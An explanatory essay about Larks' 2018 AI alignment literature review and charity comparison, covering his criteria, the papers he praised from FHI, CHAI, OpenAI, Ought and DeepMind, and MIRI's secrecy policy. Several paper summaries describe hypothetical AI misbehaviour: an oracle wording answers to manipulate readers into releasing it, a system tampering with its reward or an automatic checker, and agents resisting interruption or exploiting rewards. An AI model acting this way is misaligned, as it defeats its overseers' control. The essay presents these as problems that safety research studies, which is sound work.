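# Larks' 2018 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison

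## What the review is and how it judges research organisations

In December 2018 a private donor who writes as Larks published "2018 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison", a long survey of the year's AI safety research. He posted it to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good with money and time, and to LessWrong, a related site with a strong interest in AI. AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Larks reviewed the organisations working on it one at a time, gave his opinion of their papers, compared their output with their spending, and finished by saying which of them he would donate to. He wrote for other donors who thought that AI posed an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

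The review was Larks' third, after *2016 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity Comparison* and *2017 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity Comparison*. The format changed little from year to year. In August 2022, he announced in *Larks's Quick takes* (2022) that he was stopping after six years. He explained that the work took too much time, he had acquired many conflicts of interest, and large donors funded the field so much better than before that a small donor's choice mattered less.

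Larks worked in finance and was starting at a new hedge fund around the time he finished the 2018 edition. He had also been a summer fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) when it was still called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

Larks compared his role to that of GiveWell, which recommends charities, and that of a securities analyst, who studies companies and advises investors on which shares to buy. The GiveWell comparison is looser. Scott Alexander's *A Maximally Lazy Guide To Giving To Charity In 2019* (2019) explains that GiveWell keeps to charities it can evaluate rigorously, mostly in global health, and admits to leaving out whole categories that try to change society in vaguer ways. AI safety research is about as hard to measure as anything GiveWell leaves out. Larks had conceded in his first edition that nobody can directly measure how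 much a paper lowers the risk. He had no equivalent of GiveWell's extra years of life or an investor's profits, so he would have to rely on judgement.

### The organisations

About a dozen groups matter for what follows. As they stood in 2018:

- MIRI, in Berkeley, did mathematical research that academics were unlikely to produce, above all agent foundations: how to reason about agents that are part of the world they act in.
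- The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), at Oxford under the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had a large staff and worked on strategy as well as technical questions.
- The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Stuart Russell founded in Berkeley in 2016, concentrated on inverse reinforcement learning, that is, inferring what an agent wants from how it behaves.
- The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), at Cambridge, covered many kinds of existential risk and leaned towards strategy.
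- The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small scattered group under Seth Baum, covered similar ground on far less money.
- The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), at Oxford, employed mainly philosophers, to work on which problems matter most.
- Ought, a San Francisco non-profit, ran experiments on whether people can answer hard questions by splitting them into small ones.
- AI Impacts, with two part-time employees, studied when and how suddenly powerful AI might arrive.
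- The Foundational Research Institute (FRI), part of a German and Swiss foundation, looked for ways to avoid futures containing a great deal of suffering.
- OpenAI and Google's DeepMind built advanced AI and had safety teams of their own.
- Open Philanthropy was a large grantmaker that funded several of the others.

### What Larks read and how he judged it

Larks counted work from December 2017 to late November 2018. He included December 2017 because each edition came out before the end of its year and so missed the last month. He did not apply the dates strictly, and included a May 2017 paper on faulty reward signals because he thought he had overlooked it the year before.

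When a reader asked how he kept up with new work, especially from universities, Larks replied that he had no great system. He checked organisations' websites and some key authors' personal pages. He looked through the references in very recent papers and used Google Scholar to find papers that cited well-known ones, such as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 list of research topics. He also asked the organisations what else he should read, subscribed to a weekly newsletter by Rohin Shah of CHAI, and came across the rest by chance on social media.

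A search like this works best for groups that are already on the list and already in touch. Another commenter asked why Larks had left out Distill, a journal known for its work on interpreting neural networks. Larks said he had no principled reason; it was not really his field and he had run out of time. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's director, thanked him for the review and posted fourteen more publications by CSER researchers that he said it had not covered. Several were about biodiversity or disaster law and would probably not have influenced a donor who cared about AI, but a gap of that size still matters because the review compares output with budget.

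Larks compared the organisations informally. He wrote that he had "once again failed to reduce charity selection to a science" and had weighed productivity against resources subjectively. Dividing a group's output by its budget gives a rough idea of its average cost-effectiveness, although a donor would rather know what the next dollar will buy. Larks also estimated each group's financial reserves, as a sign of how urgently it needed money. He did not score the papers, but gave most of them a few sentences on what the authors had done, what he doubted and who might find the work useful. He singled out seven as excellent: two each from FHI and OpenAI, one each from DeepMind and GPI, and one from outside the usual organisations.

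Larks generally did not check the proofs, and he trusted that researchers had reported their simulations honestly. He usually said so when he had failed to follow an argument. That helps, but readers were still getting an informed outsider's impression of the more mathematical work.

Before publishing, Larks sent drafts of individual sections to representatives of ten organisations. One of them, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, asked him after publication to remove its section. He did so "reluctantly", and withdrew any suggestion that it might be a good place to donate. He also warned that information GCRI gave him in confidence might have affected his conclusion about it.

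Larks had personal friends at ten of the organisations, including MIRI, FHI, CHAI, CSER, OpenAI and DeepMind, and had once applied for a job at FHI. He had none at GCRI or FRI, and suggested that readers worried about bias should give those two groups extra weight, though he also had less first-hand knowledge of them. He declared that he had no romantic ties to the organisations and no financial ties except as a donor. He had raised the issue of such ties in the 2016 edition, where he complained that the disclosures in Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI were painful to read and said one would hope that analysts and their subjects did not live in the same house.

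### The opinions he started from

Larks set out a number of general views before he got to any organisation, and they account for a good many of his verdicts.

Larks gave most of the credit to papers and little to outreach, partly because interest in AI safety had grown a great deal and he could not tell who was responsible. He also believed that progress depends on persuading AI researchers, and that good technical work does this better than popular or political campaigning. In 2016 he had also argued that theorems accumulate, while each new introduction to the field tends to replace the last. This approach put CSER at a disadvantage, because its briefings for the House of Lords did not count.

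Larks gave more weight to track record than to promise, admitting that this disadvantages new groups but thinking it correct anyway. A young organisation, in Larks's view, should get its money from people who know it closely. As it matures and its quality becomes easier to verify, it can raise larger sums from less expert donors, as a start-up does on its way to becoming a public company. Papers often appear well after the research behind them, so a review of twelve months' output can overlook a group's current work and credit it for work it has already finished. Ó hÉigeartaigh pointed out that most of CSER's postdoctoral researchers arrived in mid-2016 and began finishing papers during 2017, and that most of those papers then went to peer review.

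Larks was close to hostile towards regulation. He argued that governments consult outside experts on technical policy, so no useful policy will come until leading machine learning researchers agree that it is needed. In his view, campaigners who push for it sooner risk looking like opponents of genetically modified food or nuclear power, and researchers who come to resent safety law as an encumbrance will be harder to persuade to be cautious voluntarily. He concluded that policy outreach to the general public probably does net harm. The argument rests on analogy, and its wording had barely changed since 2016. The one exception he allowed, nuclear power, weakens it a little. He thought scientists accepted strict rules there because many of those who first raised the alarm were scientists. If so, whether researchers accept regulation depends a good deal on who calls for it.

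Strategy papers discuss how AI development might go and what to do about it. Larks valued them less than he used to because fewer of them changed his mind, though he made an exception for technical strategy, such as which of two alignment methods looks more promising. But this was his third year of surveying the field, and newcomers could still learn a lot from papers that taught him nothing. He recognised this when he praised an FHI research agenda on AI governance for lowering the barriers to entry.

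Larks mildly preferred groups outside the San Francisco Bay Area, for reasons that had less to do with research. He thought that the area was very expensive and politically and socially dysfunctional, that concentrating the field in one place was bad in itself, and that funders were biased towards projects near them. A commenter later replied that it would be better to compare the output of similar organisations in the Bay Area and in England than to argue from rents and culture. The commenter also said that the Bay Area had by far the best record in the world for producing technology companies.

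Larks said he did not know how to value two approaches to AI safety against each other. Some researchers try to make present-day machine learning safer because they expect advanced AI to develop from it, while others reason directly about superintelligent systems. He said donors who favoured the first approach would lean towards CHAI and those who favoured the second towards MIRI.

Larks left out work on self-driving cars, unemployment and algorithmic bias unless it bore directly on the safety of much more capable systems. He also wrote that the vast majority of the discussion of bias came from people annoyed that systems learn from data instead of from the writer's own moral views. One commenter objected that this was far too dismissive. Another asked for any estimate, however rough, showing that bias was a large and tractable enough problem to deserve the community's attention. The first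 replied that he was objecting to Larks writing as if bias were no problem at all, and wasn't claiming that it met that standard. The objection seems right, because Larks gave no evidence for his remark about people's motives, and his rule about relevance was enough to justify leaving the subject out.

### Growth and quality

Larks based the verdicts on a simple model of how the field succeeds, called a research flywheel. Researchers identify interesting problems, and clever people become absorbed in them. Solving some of these problems gives the field credibility and prestige, which draws in more people, and the cycle repeats. On this model, a good result is valuable both for what it establishes and for the people it attracts.

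Larks wrote that money and respectability had brought many new researchers into the field and, with them, a considerable amount of poor work, including a lot of papers that amounted to "just use ML to learn ethics". He found peer review extremely bad at stopping it. He thought it was a mistake to ignore such papers, as people usually do because it takes little effort and offends nobody. Weak work can lower the field's reputation, put off able people and use up scarce funding, and every reader has to find out alone which papers are weak. Several times he had learned only by chance that people he respected had devastating criticisms of work he had admired. He also cited two cases in which the effective altruism community had openly criticised poor work by groups within it and had turned out to be right.

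Larks made the case but mostly chose not to act on it, because he disliked breaking a convention on his own. As a result, readers can't tell whether he left a paper out because he never saw it, lacked time to cover it, or thought it worthless.

Alex Flint, who had commented on drafts of the first two editions, attacked the flywheel in *Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review*. He admired Larks for stating a theory of success clearly enough to criticise, but called the theory "completely wrong". He argued that more researchers and more papers will by default make deep work harder, just as more code makes a program harder to improve and more staff make a company slower, because most people cannot ignore the mess around them. A commenter named Linda doubted that noise did so much damage. Someone at MIRI had told her that he hardly read other people's work, and she thought the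 pressure to publish constantly did more to keep academics from deep work. Flint then narrowed his claim. He was glad to help anyone who wanted to work on AI safety, but objected to using prestige to recruit people, since it attracts those who do not care about the problem and distracts those who do. Neither of them had data, but Larks's own complaint about poor papers is the sort of thing we would expect if Flint were right.

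Flint's second point also applies to the 2018 edition. He asked which research from 2012, or from 2018, had really advanced the understanding of AI safety, and found the question extremely difficult even with years of hindsight. He thought Larks was right to read the papers and form a view instead of counting them. But the review's conclusions depend on which research advanced that understanding, and in 2018 Larks was judging this within a year of the work appearing, sometimes within weeks. Donors who give every December have to rely on such early judgments, but the difficulty of making them is a reason to treat the resulting rankings as tentative.

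### A survey by topic, and a prize

Larks was pleased that someone else had attempted a review that year. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) aims to provide an accessible, up-to-date collection of references on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Everitt, Lea and Hutter, who worked at the Australian National University, arranged the material by subject: how to think about such systems, when they might arrive, what could go wrong, proposed designs, and public policy. The paper discusses organisations mainly as the owners of research agendas. One diagram links the problems in nine of these agendas, which helps because groups used different names for closely related things. For example, whether a system will cooperate when people try to correct it appears as error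 tolerance under MIRI's agent foundations agenda and as corrigibility under CHAI, and DeepMind studied a related problem as interruptibility.

Everitt and colleagues published their nine-page survey in the proceedings of a major AI conference. They did not compare anyone's output with their budget or advise donors. Larks thought the survey was mainly valuable for its one-sentence descriptions of many papers, and found that it did not engage with the arguments in depth. His own review groups work by organisation, which makes it harder to follow a single problem. Work on inferring human values, for example, appears separately under FHI, CHAI and DeepMind, so readers have to put the pieces together themselves.

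The review won first place and $999 in the EA Forum Prize for December 2018. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) ran the prize to encourage the kind of writing it wanted on the forum. The voters were three moderators and the three users who had the highest standing on the site when its new version launched. In the announcement, CEA praised Larks for advising readers how to approach such a long post, for disclosing his standards and connections, and for hiding his conclusions so that readers would reach their own first. It did not say whether he had judged the organisations correctly. Larks replied that hoping to win had definitely made him put in more time.

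Larks hid the conclusions in rot13, a simple code that replaces each letter with the one thirteen places further on in the alphabet. When Alexander recommended the 2019 edition a year later, he told his readers to search for the word "conclusions" and decode the text. He also linked directly to the top charity's donation page for anyone who didn't want to do that.

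## What the review said about CHAI, FHI, Ought and the AI companies

Much of the technical research Larks reviewed in 2018 was about how an AI system could learn what people want. The most discouraging result came from an FHI paper that Larks thought was one of the best of the year.

### FHI

Inverse reinforcement learning requires an assumption about how well people act on their preferences, usually that they choose well apart from random mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether an observer could do without such an assumption. Larks read an earlier version, *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*.

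Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person using two functions. The reward function R scores every action in every situation. The planner p turns a reward function into behaviour, and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The resulting behaviour is the policy π, so p(R) = π. The observer knows π perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that have never come up, and only has to work out which p and R produced it.

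An observer cannot tell from behaviour alone what a person wants. A woman who always chooses tea over coffee may like tea and be good at choosing what she likes, or she may hate tea and be so bad at choosing that she always gets what she likes least. If a planner p turns a reward function R into behaviour π, the anti-rational planner −p, which treats any reward function as p would treat its negative, turns −R into π too. A rational agent with reward R and a perfectly anti-rational agent with reward −R therefore behave identically in every possible situation, so watching for longer doesn't help. Any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. A system that guesses wrong could do a lot of damage. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from the paper on faulty reward signals that Larks had overlooked the year before. It implies that, whatever the system does, the person might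 have a reward function on which it falls short by at least half the largest possible amount.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out useless pairs of p and R. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying p to R gives π, so no pair can be much simpler than π itself, and some useless pairs are barely more complex than π. One is "she has no preferences at all and simply does π", which adds perhaps a line of code. Flipping the signs of p and R also adds almost no complexity, so the anti-rational explanation is about as simple as the rational one.

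Armstrong and Mindermann conjectured, but did not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the useless ones. Their reasons were that human biases are numerous and irregular and that people disagree about what counts as rational. The result about flipped signs holds even if the conjecture is false, so a preference for simplicity still could not distinguish R from −R.

Larks called this an excellent paper. He found the basic point "quite trivial" but admitted he had not understood before why it was such a problem for inverse reinforcement learning, and he thought the result about simplicity mattered more. He concluded that designers would have to build in some assumptions about human values, and suggested looking for them in psychology or evolutionary biology. Neither fully solves the problem. A psychologist who calls a choice a bias has already assumed something about what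 the person wanted, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that human goals differ from evolution's. Few people had planned to learn human values with no assumptions at all, so the practical lesson is that more data about behaviour cannot show whether the assumptions are right.

Larks also gave top marks to *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017), which is about how to stop an AI system from interfering with events that determine its reward. In the paper's example, a robot at a concert gives wristbands to people old enough to drink and later serves at the bar. It loses a point for asking to see someone's ID, and a point if it gets a wristband wrong and a human finds out, which happens 1% of the time. It gains a point for serving someone with a wristband and loses one for serving someone without. The robot gets the most points by giving everybody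 a wristband. One solution is to reward it for drinks according to whether the customer *would* have had a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's ID. The robot cannot influence that, so it gains nothing from handing out extra wristbands.

Larks found the example a little confusing, because the owner could just increase the penalty, as the economist Gary Becker proposed for crimes that often go undetected. On the paper's numbers, the penalty would have to rise from one point to about 250 before the robot started checking the ID of anyone who looked young. Larks acknowledged that the owner would have to know the chance of detection in advance to set the right penalty.

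He was more reserved about Armstrong and O'Rourke's *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), which applies the same idea to AI systems that only answer questions. A clever enough system might word its answers to manipulate readers into releasing it. In the main design, a machine occasionally hides the answer from everyone, waits to see what happens, and rewards the system for accuracy. Otherwise, people read the answer and the system gets no reward. The system can therefore get a reward only by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer.

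The system is less accurate when its predictions affect events. Armstrong and O'Rourke simulated 26 companies whose profits depended partly on the published forecast, so that a company due to make 6 would make 7.8 if the system publicly predicted 6. The system's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones. Larks thought the design was clever but said it only suits questions whose answers can be checked, and called it "a big assumption" that the system could not manipulate the automatic checker.

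Larks was less impressed by FHI's policy work. He reviewed Allan Dafoe's research agenda for GovAI, FHI's AI governance group, under FHI; GovAI had its own heading by the 2021 edition. He valued the agenda because it was useful to newcomers and dealt with threats from general AI as well as nearer-term problems. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by a large group from FHI and elsewhere, covered only the nearer-term problems. Larks said it introduced policymakers to a wide variety of threats but hardly touched on existential risk, so he expected its main benefit to be credibility for later work. He gave it less weight because he doubted that politicians could do much for AI safety. He disagreed mostly on whether policy can help with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER, one of the report's authors, who replied in the comments that it had significantly influenced the conversation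 and had introduced principles, such as when to restrict publication, that could matter more as AI advanced.

Oxford closed FHI in April 2024, after its Faculty of Philosophy had stopped it from hiring and raising money for several years.

### CHAI

CHAI researchers had a partial answer to the impossibility result. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) assumed that people choose sensibly given their beliefs, but may be wrong about how the world works. For example, someone may skid on an icy road because they misjudged the ice, not because they wanted to skid. The researchers first observe people performing tasks with known goals and work out what beliefs would make their actions sensible. They then use those beliefs to infer what people want in a new task.

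Reddy and colleagues tried this on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player must land a spacecraft between two flags. Players crashed a lot, apparently because they underestimated gravity. The program inferred that they were playing as if the game ran more slowly than it did. It then replaced each command with one that would have the effect the player seemed to expect. With this help, players crashed significantly less often and landed successfully more often. When asked to rate from 1 to 7 whether the game had carried out their intended actions, they gave an average of 5.25 with help and 2.75 without.

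Larks was "quite pleased" with the paper. He recognised that there might be no task for which we really know a person's goals, but hoped that we understand goals better in some areas than in others. The trial showed that the program could help people who were mistaken about the physics of a game, which is a narrower claim than the one he cared about. The paper tested whether the method could infer unknown rewards only on simulated users in a simple grid. There, an alternative method that tried to learn beliefs and rewards together did much worse, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result would suggest.

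In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) had the system ask questions instead of relying on observation. In their example, Alice is programming an assistant to book flights. She tells it to prefer cheap flights, sees it pick one with a stopover, and adds a penalty for stops. It then picks the $7 nonstop flight she wants, so she thinks she has finished. But she forgot to mention that she dislikes overnight flights, and the assistant buys one the next time.

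An earlier method, inverse reward design, treated Alice's instructions as evidence of what she wants, not as a definitive statement of it. That leaves the assistant unsure about overnight flights, since nothing she has done shows how she feels about them. The new method looks for the question whose answer would be most informative. It offers Alice two sets of instructions. Under the first, the assistant would choose a $6 overnight flight, and under the second, an $8 daytime flight. She chooses the second set, and the assistant learns that she would pay at least $2 more to avoid flying overnight.

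Mindermann and colleagues found that, when the sets of options were small, the method did better in new situations than the earlier one after as few as five questions. Larks thought it was "a very clever idea" but wanted more examples. A bigger weakness is that no people took part in the evaluation. The researchers simulated the answers with the same model of human choice that the method uses to interpret them, so real people would probably be harder to learn from.

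Larks often valued CHAI's papers for uses that their authors had not emphasised. Milli and colleagues showed that it takes fewer questions to copy a machine learning model if you ask how its output would change when the input changes. Their paper was about the demand that AI systems explain their decisions, a subject Larks did not think very important. But he suggested questioning people in the same way, by asking what would make them more likely to pull a lever instead of repeatedly asking whether they would pull it. He gave no evidence that people can answer such questions accurately.

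Larks praised Rohin Shah's weekly Alignment Newsletter most highly, calling it amazingly detailed and "an excellent project". 2018 was the first year he had tried to review CHAI in detail, and he was impressed by the quality and amount of its work.

### OpenAI and Ought

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, OpenAI's Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) noted that inverse reinforcement learning needs an accurate model of human thinking, which nobody can check because nobody can observe people's true preferences. They proposed amplification instead, in which a person's judgement guides the training directly.

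A person takes a question that is too hard to answer alone and splits it into smaller ones. Copies of the AI model answer these, and the person combines their answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer by itself. At first the model's answers are worthless, so it learns only what the person can work out unaided. Once it can handle easy questions, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, which it then learns to answer by itself. If all goes well, the final model does roughly what a huge team of copies of the person would do.

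Christiano and colleagues tested this on five small computing problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers, and it needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split up a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a short program, rather than a person, split up the questions, so the researchers said the experiments gave no indication of whether people could split up interesting real-world tasks.

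Larks called the paper excellent and "clearly a very important paper", though he too would have liked to see a human in the loop. He also wondered why the model was not trained on the smaller questions as well. The paper partly answers this by saying that the training questions have to include the kinds of smaller question that come up along the way. In his section on MIRI, Larks summarised a more serious objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, that most ways of combining copies would not keep them aligned and that the errors would multiply with every round. The experiments could not test this, since they used problems that had known answers and did not involve human values.

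Ought studied the human part that the OpenAI experiments had left out. Its project, factored cognition, gave people a web app for splitting questions into parts that others could answer separately. Suppose the question is whether Ada Lovelace lived longer than Charles Babbage:

1. The first person asks how old each of them was at death.
2. A second person, who sees only the question about Lovelace, asks when she was born and when she died. The answers are 1815 and 1852, so this person reports 36 or 37.
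3. A third person does the same for Babbage, gets 1791 and 1871, and reports 79 or 80.
4. The first person compares the two reports and answers no.

No one needs to see the whole problem, and anyone can check each step. Larks understood this as the reason to hope the approach would be safer than machine learning systems whose reasoning is hidden. The approach has difficulty with questions that are hard to divide. To judge whether a long argument is convincing, for example, someone may have to read all of it to know what to ask.

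Ought also contributed to *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, by Evans and colleagues. They asked people to make rough numerical estimates and answer political fact-checking questions, and recorded how the answers changed when people had more time. If a system could predict someone's considered opinion from their answer after 30 seconds, researchers could collect judgements on difficult subjects much more cheaply. The authors got worse machine learning results than they had expected, and described problems with the dataset. Larks admired their honesty and said he had also run into problems when he tried the website.

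Larks said he understood Ought's work less well than other groups' work, partly because Ought was new and did not focus on publishing papers. His caution looks reasonable in hindsight, since he reported in the 2019 edition that Ought's first approach seemed to have worked less well than hoped. Ought later built Elicit, an AI research assistant, which became a separate company in 2023.

OpenAI's other excellent paper was *AI Safety via Debate*, by Irving, Christiano and Amodei. It proposes that two powerful AI systems argue for different answers while a less capable but trusted judge decides which has been more helpful. Larks compared this to a trial in which two brilliant legal teams try to persuade an ordinary jury. He wrote that honesty should be the best strategy as long as it is easier to expose a lie than to tell a convincing one. He called the idea very clever and liked the paper's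 demonstration with images of handwritten digits. He raised no real doubts, although the proposal depends on lies being easier to expose, and a test with digits is weak evidence that they are when a person has to judge a complicated argument.

Other researchers took up both amplification and debate. Many of the plans in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) use the basic amplification method. Irving later joined the UK's AI Security Institute, where in 2025 he and his colleagues set out what researchers would have to show before anyone could rely on debate to argue that an AI system was safe.

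### DeepMind

DeepMind's most successful entry was *AI Safety Gridworlds*, by Leike and colleagues. Its simple environments test whether an AI system moving around a grid will resist interruption, cause side effects, exploit a badly specified reward, or fail when conditions change. Larks thought shared tests had helped machine learning progress, and that these could do the same for safety. He hoped it would one day seem odd for a machine learning paper not to report results on them.

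Larks called the gridworlds paper excellent but worried that researchers could make a system pass by giving it information it should not have, or could tune it to the tests without making it safer. He also preferred proofs of safety to safety features added afterwards. Apart from a blog post by Alex Turner, he had found only one paper from the following year that used the gridworlds rather than just citing them. Low use matters more for a set of tests than for a theorem, because tests are useful only if people run them.

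Larks was less enthusiastic about DeepMind's research agenda on reward modelling, in which people train small AI systems to help them judge larger ones. The agenda resembled Christiano's work, and Larks thought it was mainly significant because DeepMind's safety team had chosen to focus on it.

### Which papers he called excellent

Larks called seven papers excellent. Five were the papers on impossibility, indifference, amplification, debate and gridworlds. In the sixth, Andreas Mogensen of GPI argued that altruists who dislike risk should care more about preventing existential catastrophe, for much the same reason that cautious people buy insurance. The seventh, *The Moral Machine Experiment*, was a very large online survey about whom self-driving cars should save in an accident.

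A second count also comes to seven if it includes only papers. Larks also used the word for Shah's newsletter and, in passing, for Turner's blog post. None of the seven papers came from CHAI or GCRI.

The survey is a surprising choice, since Larks had said that companies would solve the safety of self-driving cars by themselves. He liked it because the researchers had asked people for their moral views rather than substituting those of programmers or politicians. The other six are mainly valuable for an argument, a method or a set of tests, and any experiments they include are small.

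## MIRI's decision to keep research private, and the problem it posed

None of the seven papers came from MIRI either. Larks had very little new MIRI research to judge in 2018, and a few weeks before he published the review, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its future results private.

### The policy and MIRI's reasons

Nate Soares (2018), MIRI's executive director, announced the policy on 22 November in a post called *2018 Update*, which he wrote with several colleagues. MIRI's research would be nondisclosed by default, meaning that results would stay inside the organisation unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular benefit to safety. A year earlier, Larks had understood that MIRI would do secret research mostly in addition to its existing programmes, and he had not expected nearly everything to become secret.

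Soares described MIRI's aim as "deconfusion", which means learning to think about a subject without talking nonsense. He gave the example of infinity. At ten he was confused about what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation, as were the best mathematicians of 1700. By twenty he no longer was, because he had learned the coherent concepts that later mathematicians worked out. He thought people were still similarly confused about AI, and that nobody could yet state the alignment problem precisely. Besides working on agent foundations, MIRI had been looking since 2017 for an alternative to gradient descent, the method of repeated small corrections by which modern machine learning systems learn. It wanted a method whose results people could understand and direct more easily.

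MIRI kept its research private partly to work faster. Soares believed that AI might soon threaten human survival, and that researchers would get further if they did not have to explain and defend every intuition. He also didn't think outsiders would lose much. He compared MIRI's ideas to Michael Faraday's hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams on electromagnetism, which most scientists could skip and wait for James Clerk Maxwell to condense into a few equations. Machine learning researchers were not using MIRI's earlier theories, and Soares kept meeting people who had read its papers and misunderstood what they were for.

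He also thought that privacy helped people think. MIRI's researchers knew that an idea about alignment might help someone build more powerful AI, and they tended to shy away from ideas whose consequences they had not had time to consider. MIRI tried closed rooms and retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be released without a long and irritating approval process. Researchers reported that they thought more freely there and discussed a wider range of ideas. Soares relied on these impressions and his own, and offered no comparison of the results. When Rob Bensinger (2018) shared the announcement on LessWrong in *On MIRI's new research directions*, David Manheim commented that biosecurity has a similar problem, because people in the field avoid discussing in public how to prevent an attack in case they give somebody the idea.

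Soares used two analogies to explain the risk of aiding capabilities research. The first is interval arithmetic. Computers normally round their results, and the errors can build up unnoticed. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound. For a number between 3.9 and 4.1, it gives a square root between about 1.97 and 2.03. This makes a calculation more trustworthy but no faster, so publishing the method would not help anyone build more powerful AI. If MIRI's discoveries were like this, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible.

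The second analogy is probability theory. It was central to how researchers discovered machine learning, even though it cannot recognise a cat in a photograph and a programmer can build a system that does so without thinking much about probability. If MIRI's discoveries were like this, publishing them could speed up dangerous AI in a way nobody had foreseen.

Soares thought it was very hard to predict which kind of discovery MIRI would make, and that finding out could take a long time. He accepted that the danger would be smaller if existing methods were close to producing human-level AI, since MIRI's ideas would then have little time to influence capabilities research. But MIRI's staff disagreed about how close human-level AI was, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if time was short. He expected to share the work once MIRI understood it well enough to explain it simply, but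 he set no date.

Soares wrote that the policy would make recruiting harder, reduce the feedback MIRI got and make it less useful to other researchers. It would also make fundraising harder, because donors could not easily tell whether MIRI's work was worth supporting. He wrote that these drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier, and that it could manage them now partly because it was less short of money.

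### Larks's dilemma

Larks found MIRI's decision "very awkward to deal with". He agreed that safety research can turn up infohazards, true information whose spread could cause harm, and that researchers who find them should keep them private. But if donors pay only for what they can see, a group that makes a dangerous discovery has to publish it or lose money, and more cautious groups may avoid any subject that could lead to such a discovery. Larks added that if saving the world required secret research, somebody would have to do it, and it was not clear that anyone was much better suited than MIRI.

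Any group can say that its work is important and has to be secret, so donors who accept this claim will be easy to exploit. Larks suggested that a group might also publish nothing because it had failed to produce anything publishable, because its members enjoyed believing they had exciting secrets, or because they were doing something bad and didn't want to get caught. He didn't accuse MIRI of any of these. But honest people can fail or deceive themselves, so a donor who trusts MIRI's staff to be honest still can't rule out the first two explanations.

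The figures in this example are invented and come from neither Larks nor MIRI. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 50% chance that a research group is making real progress, a 30% chance that it is failing and a 20% chance that it is fooling itself. The group then publishes nothing for a year. If groups had no secrecy policy, one making progress might be silent 20% of the time, one failing 90% and one fooling itself 95%. Out of 100 such groups, we would expect 56 to be silent, of which 10 would be making progress, 27 failing and 19 fooling themselves. The donor's belief in progress should fall from 50% to about 18%.

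Now suppose that the group has a secrecy policy, so it would be silent 95% of the time even if it were making progress. The same calculation leaves the donor's belief at about 51%, roughly where he started. The policy keeps silence from counting against a good group, but it also protects a bad one. The donor will learn hardly anything more from further years of silence.

This treats the policy as neutral. If groups with nothing to show were twice as likely to adopt one as groups with progress to report, the announcement alone would cut the donor's belief in progress from 50% to 33%. MIRI's history gives some reason to think it was not covering up a failure. Larks knew of a case in 2010 when MIRI withheld something for similar reasons. A commenter on his 2019 edition pointed out that MIRI had also spent almost six months deciding whether to release logical induction, a method for assigning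 sensible probabilities to unproven mathematical statements. This was one of its best results, so MIRI had been cautious even when it had something to show.

Larks also worried that if the best work stays hidden, the field will look unproductive and put off new researchers. On his flywheel model, secrecy means that newcomers never see the interesting problems and nobody earns prestige for solving them. Others had raised similar points on LessWrong in 2018. Ben Pace thought the policy was sensible for making research progress but a very bad way to build a field. Donald Hobson pointed out that people who might join MIRI in five years were learning from its existing work, and would happily read rough notes if MIRI had no time to write papers. Alex Turner, who was planning a dissertation on related problems, feared he would only rediscover what MIRI already knew.

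Soares had already partly answered this concern by arguing that small groups often do the early conceptual work in a science and that their ideas spread quickly once they make sense. If he is right, and MIRI's ideas do eventually make sense, the field loses less by waiting than Larks feared.

### Ways out

Larks thought donors might be able to simply trust the researchers if they were people of impeccable morals whose moral code the donor understood. He did not believe this was true of MIRI or many other organisations. Even if it were, trust would only solve the problem of dishonesty, since people of excellent character can spend years on an approach that does not work.

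Larks also suggested that large donors could read the secret research and vouch for it. Small donors could then rely on their judgment, or MIRI could decide it no longer needed small donors. He joked that if MIRI was doing this, it had kept it secret from him, which was perhaps reassuring.

Open Philanthropy had already done something similar with MIRI's public research. In 2016 it gave MIRI $500,000 despite strong reservations about MIRI's approach and difficulty judging the research's technical quality. In October 2017 it gave $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy explained in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* that the main new evidence was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation. It didn't name the researcher or publish the review. When a philosopher of science wrote to ask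 about the decision, Open Philanthropy replied that it didn't have permission to share the reviewer's identity or reasoning.

A small donor who followed Open Philanthropy would have been trusting its judgement of an unnamed person's opinion. The endorsement was also weaker than the sum suggests. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of MIRI's research after weighing its technical advisers' views, and concluded only that the work had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. Logical induction was at least public, so anyone who could follow the mathematics could read it and disagree, but outsiders could not do that with the research MIRI had started in 2017.

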